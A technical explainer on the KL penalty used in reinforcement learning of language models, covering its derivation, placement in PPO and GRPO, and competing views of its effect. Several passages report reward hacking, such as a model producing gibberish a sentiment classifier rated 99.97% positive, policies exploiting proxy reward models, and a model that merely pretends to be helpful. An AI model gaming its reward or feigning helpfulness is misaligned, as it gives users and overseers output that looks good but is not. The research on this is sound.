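# What the token-level KL penalty does in language model reinforcement learning

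## The objective, the reference model and the per-token penalty

The token-level KL penalty is a term in the objective used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from an earlier stage. For each token the model generates, they compare the probabilities that the model and the frozen copy assign to it, and subtract a penalty from the objective based on the difference. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this penalty the most popular way to control such training and reports that most implementations use it as of 2026. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about how it affects the model.

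### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

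π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt and every token before position t. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written π, and each token is an action.

The reward comes from either a learned model or a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or small sets of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Its output is a proxy for what people want. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases, along with a small set of formatting rules. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because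 it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, because a labeller judges a finished summary and a checker needs a final answer to check. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) scores only entire summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, uses the same setup, in which the model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one reward, and the episode ends.

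A policy gradient update turns these numbers into changes in the model's parameters. The training program samples a batch of responses, scores them, and works out for each token an advantage A_t, which is how much better things went than expected. It then moves the parameters in the direction

average over sampled tokens of A_t × ∇ log π(y_t | s_t)

where ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) is the direction that makes token y_t more probable. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The method never differentiates the reward itself, so a checker need only return a number. The price is that one number says very little about a long response. If a thousand-token proof contains a single false step, the simplest scheme gives all thousand tokens the same advantage.

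### The objective

With the penalty included, training aims to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is the frozen copy, and the coefficient β sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is

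KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

The order of the arguments matters, and putting the reference first in the same example gives about 0.51. The penalty in the objective is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over samples from the policy, whereas the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over samples from the reference. As Lambert explains, the reverse KL is large when the policy puts substantial probability on something that is unlikely under the reference. It penalizes the policy much less for dropping something the reference makes likely. If the reference gives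 two answers probability 1/2 each and the policy drops one entirely, the reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

The reference model varies between projects. Ouyang and colleagues used a model they had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so staying close to the reference meant staying close to a trained assistant. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero and started reinforcement learning from the pretrained base model, so the reference was a predictor of raw text.

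### From whole responses to single tokens

The objective compares distributions over whole responses, and nobody could enumerate those. The product formula provides a way round. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so for any one response

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

Each term on the right is the log-ratio of one token: how much more probability the policy gives it than the reference does, on a log scale. A log-ratio of 1 nat means about 2.7 times as much. Now average both sides over responses sampled from π. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π_ref), by definition. On the right, hold the preceding text s_t fixed and average over the next token alone: the average log-ratio is, again by definition, the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the preceding texts as well gives the chain rule:

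KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ]

The KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) uses this equality to turn a penalty on sequences into one that a training program can add up token by token.

The KL penalty weights the divergence in each context by how often the policy reaches that context, as a two-token example shows. The reference chooses between A and B with equal probability at both positions. The policy chooses A with probability 0.9 at the first position. After an A it matches the reference exactly, and after a B it again chooses A with probability 0.9. The first position contributes 0.37 nats. The second contributes 0.04, because the same 0.37 nats applies only in the tenth of cases that began with B. The total is about 0.40 nats. The policy can therefore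 differ greatly from the reference in contexts it rarely reaches and add little to the penalty.

The chain rule describes averages. When the policy gives a single sampled token less probability than the reference does, the token's log-ratio is negative and it receives a small bonus. Per-token divergences can also be small in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue book passages with 24 tokens of cheerful text and held the divergence near 10 nats per continuation, or roughly 0.4 nats per token.

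### Two places to put the penalty

Developers add the KL penalty in one of two places, and two algorithms illustrate the difference. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. To keep those steps small, it clips the objective so that moving a token's probability beyond a set limit, for example 20% from its value when the batch was sampled, brings no further gain. PPO usually also trains a critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response, and the advantage is the outcome relative to that prediction.

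In RLHF with PPO, the penalty normally goes in the reward. Each token receives −β times its log-ratio, treated as a constant, and the last token also receives the score for the whole response. For example, if a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, a score of 1 and a β of 0.1, the tokens receive −0.05, +0.02 and 0.90. These sum to 0.87, which equals the score minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response.

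*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The paper notes that a critic is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term that the software differentiates directly. The paper's stated reason is that a penalty in the reward would complicate the calculation of the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also replaced the plain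 log-ratio with another estimator of the KL divergence, which may change the gradient.

Moving the KL term from the reward to the loss also changed the effect of β. In the loss, β weighs the KL term, in nats, against rewards that GRPO has already rescaled within each group, so the same value has a different effect in each placement. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and only the KL term moves the policy on that question. Values of β also differ widely among projects with the same placement. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which is called a reference reset.

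The same algorithms sometimes include a second KL term, which often causes confusion. Schulman and colleagues tried penalizing divergence from π_old, the policy that sampled the current batch, as an alternative to clipping. Its best average score on seven robotics tasks was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. This penalty limits the size of each update, but not how far the policy can move over the whole of training, because π_old changes too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) has both π_old and π_ref in its objective and explicitly states that they are different policies.

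### Where the penalty came from

Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to compose melodies using tunes from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory. The objective came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. They used it because hand-written rules are an incomplete account of good music, because they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs, and because they wanted its output to stay varied. One comparison supports the second reason. When they trained on the rules alone, the average probability that the frozen copy assigned to the network's notes fell to about 0.026, the same as for random choice among the 38 possible actions. The versions that took the frozen copy into account stayed above that level. In a second experiment,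 on generating molecules, they found that a network could collect reward by repeatedly writing the same trivial molecule, so they added further penalties to the reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from becoming near-deterministic. It keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are still valid. For their style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to supply coherence. To test this last purpose, they removed the penalty and trained the model to maximise a classifier's rating of positive sentiment. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing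 the penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus still gave gibberish, so randomness alone could not replace the penalty in that setting. However, the experiment compared training with and without a penalty on a crude reward, so it doesn't show how much penalty a better reward would need.

In the same project, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that pushed the model towards the worst-rated content while still pulling it towards natural language. The model produced sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, and the penalty kept that text fluent without correcting its content.

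In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so the choice of β did not reliably determine the final divergence. Some experiments therefore fixed a target divergence and used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2% per step until the policy reached it.

Stiennon and colleagues kept two of the purposes: to act as an entropy bonus, and to keep the policy's outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data. They had limited evidence for the second. They trained summarisation policies at a range of β values against an early reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation human preference diverged from the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This shows that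 over-optimising against the reward model is a real danger and that the danger grows as the penalty weakens, but it doesn't show whether the penalty does anything that stopping the training earlier would not.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) added the penalty at each token to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. Even with the penalty, their models got worse on public language benchmarks, and to fix this they mixed gradients from the original pretraining data into the update. At least at the β they used, the penalty did not preserve everything the models had learned in earlier training.

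These reasons are claims about what happens in training, and some later developers have assumed the opposite. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty encourages exploration, but *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removed it to allow more exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, also leaves it out.

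These choices reflect three views of the penalty. Some researchers think it determines the final policy, because the reward, the reference and β together define a single best policy. Others think real training stops well short of that optimum, so the penalty only slows the policy's drift away from the reference. A third group thinks developers can drop the penalty, at least when a program checks the answers and other parts of the algorithm already keep the updates small.

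## The view that the penalty fixes the final policy

On the first view, the KL penalty changes what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Training is an attempt to reach the one policy that maximises the penalised objective. The argument is mathematically sound, and the dispute is over whether real training meets its assumptions.

The case is clearest when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that there are infinitely many such policies. One that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the variety of the reference policy's correct answers. Adding a KL penalty of any size leaves only one optimal policy.

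### Deriving the optimal policy

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every response. Differentiating J with respect to π(y) gives that marginal value:

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = constant

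Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and the constant Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation using a Lagrange multiplier.

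Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this back into the objective cancels the reference:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*). That divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. The result also holds for a token-level penalty, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole responses.

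### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference gives a probability of 0.08 to correct answer A, 0.02 to correct answer B, and 0.90 to all wrong answers combined. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows.

| β | A | B | Wrong | KL(π* ‖ π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.768 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.361 | 0.090 | 0.549 | 0.41 |
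| 0.25 | 0.687 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.7997 | 0.1999 | 0.0004 | 2.30 |

The total probability of a correct answer is about 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. The odds of A to B are 4 to 1 in every row, because the reward multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

A policy that is always correct must diverge from the reference by at least minus the logarithm of the reference's chance of being correct, which here is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If a policy puts all its probability on A and B, its divergence is ln 10 plus its divergence from the 0.8 and 0.2 split, so it reaches the minimum by keeping that split. Dymetman proves the general result that the closest fully correct policy is the reference conditioned on correctness, which the paper calls the filtered model. The optimal policy approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero.

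Any divergence beyond 2.30 nats is drift that was not needed to earn the reward. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 2.53 nats, and one that always answers B has 3.91. A policy that splits its answers equally between A and B also has 2.53, although it is more varied than the filtered model. So the penalty favours the reference's proportions rather than variety itself.

Training without the penalty produces a different final policy, even in this tiny case. If the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for A, one for B and one for wrong answers, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, a correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the policy produces it. A's score therefore rises four times as fast as B's at first. By the time the policy is 99% correct, the odds of A to B have gone from 4 to 1 to about 88 to 1. With the penalty, the odds can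 settle only at 4 to 1. This is the strongest reason to think that the penalty changes what the model learns.

*RL's Razor* (2025) presents a theorem that policy gradient, without a penalty, converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one when the reward is binary and the set of available policies is convex. This appears to make the penalty unnecessary here, but the argument treats training as a series of exact projections, first onto the fully correct policies and then back onto the policies the model can represent. In the three-answer example, a single such projection gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Small gradient steps follow a different path, along which A gains probability at B's expense.

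The example also shows why a single β suits some questions and not others. Dymetman recommends choosing a target rate of correctness and calculating β from it. Raising the rate from 10% to 95% means multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 171, which requires a β of about 0.19. The same β raises the rate from 50% to 99.4% on a question that the reference gets right half the time, but only from 0.1% to 15% on one that it gets right once in a thousand attempts.

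*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports such a contrast in a half-billion-parameter model trained at six values of β. On the PantryPlan task, the policy trained at β = 0.3 scored 0.931 for diversity, close to the initial policy's 0.91, and found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On a second task, MathIR, the same β cut that success rate to 20.7%, while another method, which rehearses verified solutions, reached 81.6%. One possible reason is that, according to the formula, a reward of 1 at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28, which is plenty if the reference is often right but far too little if it almost never is.

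### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same shape as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimal policy is the distribution of the reference's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

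Other values of β change the weight of the evidence. Dividing the reward by 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times, as if ten independent judges had each approved the text. One reader, commenting on a later work about the Bayesian reading, objected that developers in practice use much weaker penalties than the reading calls for, which might be like updating on data that contains every example 50 times.

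Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers face two separate problems, choosing a target distribution and approximating it. Reinforcement learning with the penalty approximates the target by variational inference, which searches for the policy closest to the posterior. A developer can instead sample from the target without any training, by drawing answers from the frozen reference, keeping every correct one, and keeping each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). At β = 1, this keeps 37% of the wrong answers, and 23% of the remaining answers are correct, as in the table. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for agents that developers can only query, restates the proof for whole trajectories.

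Korbak and colleagues offer a further argument for treating the penalty as part of the problem's definition. Reward maximisation without the penalty makes language models degenerate, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well. They infer that the divergence is responsible for the success. The inference is reasonable for fluency and variety, but it doesn't show that a trained policy has come close to the posterior.

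People also disagree about whether the posterior is the desirable policy, and mathematics cannot settle that question. In a comment on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader objected that a model should usually give the output that looks best, which is not random, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly. Staying close to web text seemed to this reader "more of a hack". Another reader disagreed, arguing that if people never manage to give good feedback on complex tasks, staying close to existing data is an important guard against optimising for bad feedback. In a separate exchange, about models that query search engines or talk with people, one participant said the difference depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

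Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. A short calculation partly explains it. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relationship holds across the optimal policies for different values of β, and there is no obvious reason for a training run at one fixed β to follow it.

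*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the Bayesian reading in an argument about safety. It proposes treating a pretrained model as a predictor and getting useful work from it by conditioning, that is, by asking what text would follow given some observation. Reinforcement learning might spoil this by turning the predictor into something else, such as an agent with goals. In *Interactions with other approaches*, the part on fine-tuning, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, in which the trained model still predicts text, but under a particular condition. If the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

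Based on this reading, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which makes the condition explicit. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the relative odds of any two responses can change by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

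They regard results about the limit of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and note that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of response, which should not happen in that limit. Even perfect convergence would fix the distribution of responses only for the prompts used in training. A reward for helpfulness fits both the condition "this is a very helpful AI" and the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and these could still lead to different behaviour on other prompts.

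### What the view predicts

If training reaches π*, a response with zero probability under the reference stays impossible, since any probability on it would make the penalty infinite. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice rare responses should be able to grow only by a limited factor. At realistic settings, that limit may be too high to matter. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, calculate that with β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e^1000, or about 10^434. With a factor that large, it hardly matters how unlikely a correct answer was under the reference. The reference still determines the balance among responses with equal rewards.

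The view's most distinctive prediction is that equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds at every β. If two correct answers earn the same reward and one is a thousand times as likely as the other under the reference policy, it is also a thousand times as likely under the optimal policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings give target distributions with little diversity for this kind of reason.

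*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes the penalty's role more directly. In its account, maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. This is wrong about ties at the optimum, where A and B stay at 4 to 1 without any tuning, but it is plausible as a description of training. In the three-answer example, dropping B while staying fully correct lowers the objective by only 0.022 at β = 0.1, and by 0.0002 at β = 0.001. With differences this small, noise in the updates could easily determine whether the policy keeps B.

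On this view, training should also end at the same policy wherever it starts, because the objective has one maximum. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves convergence for an idealised algorithm that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy with finitely many actions. However, the reference has to stay fixed for the end point to be stable. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a reference that limits the change at each iteration, and need not constrain the final solution, from one that carries prior knowledge and shapes that solution.

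Reference resets fall between these cases. If every round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference, then m rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/m. Ten rounds at β = 1 would take the three-answer policy from 10% correct to 99.96%, with A and B still at 4 to 1. Resets therefore remove the trade-off between reward and divergence, but in the ideal case they preserve the odds between answers with equal reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method, ProRL, that uses resets because training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective. This stall is consistent with a stable end point, but a policy can also stop improving well short of π*.

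### Testing the premises

The predictions depend on three premises: training converges, the software computes the right gradient, and the model can represent π*.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula on a nine-billion-parameter model. They had the model choose only the next item from a short list, either a safety test or a step in checking a physics solution, so they could measure the probabilities by drawing 4,096 samples from each starting point. They put the penalty in the reward at each token and reset the reference after each of eight rounds. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes in probability was 0.76 for the safety task and 0.89 for the physics task.

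The policy moved in roughly the predicted direction but not as far, as if β were about three times its nominal value. The gap closed when Song and Zhu raised β to 1.5 or more, or gave each round eight times as much training (learning rate times number of steps). Because they estimated the effective β from the same runs, the correlations are evidence for the pattern of the changes but not for their size. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, which makes this a favourable setting for the theory.

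Results from long mathematical reasoning fit this view less well. Jia and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with three combinations of reward gap and β, for which the gap divided by β was 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Even e^200 is about 10^87, so the three optimal policies would be practically identical and almost always correct. Yet runs with higher ratios plateaued earlier, and runs with lower ratios reached lower final accuracy. The optimum cannot explain these differences, so they must come from the path that training took. The view that the penalty only slows drift starts from this observation.

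The second premise fails if the program differentiates the wrong quantity, because the updates may then lead to a different policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine what weighting each form of the penalty needs to give an exact gradient when the samples come from an older policy.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions a language model can represent. The reason is easiest to see for the filtered model, where Bayes' rule gives the probability of each next token as

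π_ref(y_t | s_t) × P(correct | s_t, y_t) / P(correct | s_t)

Here P(correct) is the chance that the reference would reach a correct answer if it continued from that point. To match the filtered model exactly, the policy's probabilities for the first word of a proof would already have to reflect how likely each possible opening is to succeed.

When the model cannot represent π*, training can at best find the closest policy the model can represent, and at small β that policy may be very different from the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy keeps the correct answers in their reference proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. A second is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer. The second has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064. A developer who lowers β to get closer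 to the filtered model may therefore end up with a policy that gives the same answer almost every time.

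## The view that the penalty only slows drift

On the second view, training stops long before the policy gets near π*, so developers can't learn much about the final model from the formula for π*. The penalty matters only because it reduces how far the policy moves before training stops. A developer could get much the same result by leaving out the penalty and stopping sooner.

The view comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how true quality changes as a policy learns to score higher on an imperfect reward model.

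### The gold reward model

Measuring true quality with human labellers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy using PPO and scored the results with the gold model.

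The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. In runs without a penalty it followed

R = d(α − β_RL log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here α and β_RL are fitted constants, and β_RL is not the penalty's coefficient. The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β_RL − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β_RL and roughly the same α, so a policy trained against them could move further before quality fell. The formula was fitted to data, not derived from a theory, and it can't be right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

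Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The divergence levelled off with stronger penalties and kept growing with weaker ones. But the gold score followed the same curve against divergence whatever the penalty, so they called the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, which is why they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

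They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. The result also applies only within one training method. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, needed far less divergence than PPO, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They therefore advised against using divergence to compare methods.

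### A policy with two outcomes

A very small model shows why a penalty might act only as a brake. Suppose there are two possible responses, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. Let p be the probability of the right one, s its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and s0 the log-odds under the reference. A small increase in s raises p at the rate p(1 − p). Each unit of p adds 1 to the expected reward and β(s − s0) to the penalty, so the gradient of the objective is

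dJ/ds = p(1 − p) × [1 − β(s − s0)]

The 1 in the brackets is the push from the reward, and β(s − s0) is the resistance from the penalty, which grows with distance from s0. They balance at s = s0 + 1/β, which is also the optimum given by the formula for π*. The two views therefore share an equation but differ on whether a run ever reaches that point.

The factor p(1 − p) makes that hard, because wrong answers become too rare to learn much from as the policy improves. Near perfect accuracy, each further nat of log-odds takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time.

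| β | Distance to the balance point, nats | Wrong answers at the balance point | Share of the reward's push cancelled at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 77% | (never reaches 99%) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 2,450 | 68% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 in 8 billion | 27% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 10^433 | 0.7% |

At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, no run will reach the balance point. The penalty slows training only slightly, and reaching 99% accuracy takes about half a percent more training than without it. At β = 0.1, the penalty slows training substantially well before the end. GRPO's rescaling of rewards moves the balance point further out. In groups of 16 responses, when nearly all answers are right, the rescaling is equivalent to multiplying the reward gap by about 3.9, so a β of 0.04 stops the policy at roughly 97 nats instead of 25.

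With only two outcomes, early stopping can produce exactly the same policy as the penalty. A single number, s, describes the whole policy, and an unpenalised run passes through every value of s on its way up. If a penalised run settles at s = 2, a developer can get the same policy by stopping an unpenalised run when it reaches s = 2.

### More reward per nat

This equivalence fails once there is a third outcome. In the earlier example with two correct answers, A and B, an unpenalised run that reaches 99% accuracy has a divergence of 2.40 nats and shifts the odds between them to about 88 to 1. The penalised optimum with the same accuracy, at a β of about 0.15, keeps the odds at 4 to 1 and has a divergence of 2.22 nats, so stopping the unpenalised run at a different time cannot produce the same policy.

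The penalised optimum earns the highest reward possible at its own divergence. A policy with the same divergence and a higher reward would have a higher value of the objective, which is impossible because the optimum maximises the objective.

Defenders of the first view can raise this point against Gao and colleagues, whose own data support it. At a given divergence, their penalised runs had higher proxy scores than their unpenalised ones. Policies with different proxy scores must be different, so the penalty changed what the model learned, even though its effect on the gold score is fairly described as "akin to early stopping".

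The extra proxy reward most likely did not show up in the gold score because the penalised policies got it by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the underlying point that a policy confined to a smaller region around the reference is still maximising a flawed reward. If this explanation is right, the result depends on the reward being flawed. With an accurate checker, more reward per nat would be a real gain, and the experiment gives no reason to think that early stopping would match it.

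### Later tests

Later work confirms the rise and fall of quality more clearly than the claim about early stopping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They tested three such methods with three model sizes and seven values of β, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The same formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results only weakly support the logarithm in the formula. Runs with loose penalties did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. All of these runs had some penalty, so they don't show what stopping an unpenalised run early would have achieved.

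*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty's coefficient, β, and found nearly the same curve of reward against divergence for PPO and another algorithm. This fits the idea that β mainly selects a point on a curve, though the reward measured was the proxy. Lambert takes the opposite position to Gao and colleagues, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence but may require more training steps to reach that divergence.

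Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer to repeating the original experiment. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write short summaries, used an eight-billion-parameter gold model, and tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2. Larger values kept the policy at lower divergences but reduced exploration. They argue that the penalty controls how far the policy moves, not in which direction. Even with the β they selected, 0.01, the win rate against reference summaries reached 55.8% during training, then fell to 21.0% by the end, so although the penalty slowed the drift, a developer would still have needed to know when to stop training.

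Their own method gives less weight to updates whose direction would flip if the reward model changed slightly. It ended at 60.0%, and the reward model remained more accurate than under ordinary training at the same divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also describes a method that avoids over-optimisation at larger divergences than those at which the KL penalty fails. Both results show that a policy can safely move far from the reference model if it moves in the right direction. They don't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared penalties within a single method.

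The best evidence against the early-stopping claim comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow general instructions, with and without a penalty, and stopped every run early. The penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion one, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion one. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should not have improved runs that were already stopped early.

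The comparison has some weaknesses. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for the penalised runs but tuned nothing equivalent for the unpenalised ones. They also put the penalty in the loss, whereas Gao and colleagues put it in the reward. Finally, the β values that Ackermann and colleagues searched, 0.03 to 0.15, are large. With a reward gap of 1, the two-outcome model predicts that such penalties cancel between a fifth and all of the reward's push at 99% accuracy. Even in this simple model, the penalty has more than a weak slowing effect at these values, so the results are little evidence about a run at β = 0.001.

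### Limits on distance and limits on speed

If the penalty serves to determine how far the policy moves from the reference, a developer might as well set that distance directly. The adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues does this by adjusting β until the divergence matches a target, so β becomes a result of training instead of a setting. In the two-outcome model, with a reference that is right 10% of the time and a target of 1 nat, the policy settles at 69% accuracy and β at about 0.33, whatever value β started from. The controller is slow, since at 2% per step a tenfold change in β takes about 116 steps.

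The differences between seeds that led Ziegler and colleagues to use the controller support the drift view. If every run had reached the single optimum for its β, the seed would not have mattered, but runs whose policies are still changing when training ends can easily finish with different ones.

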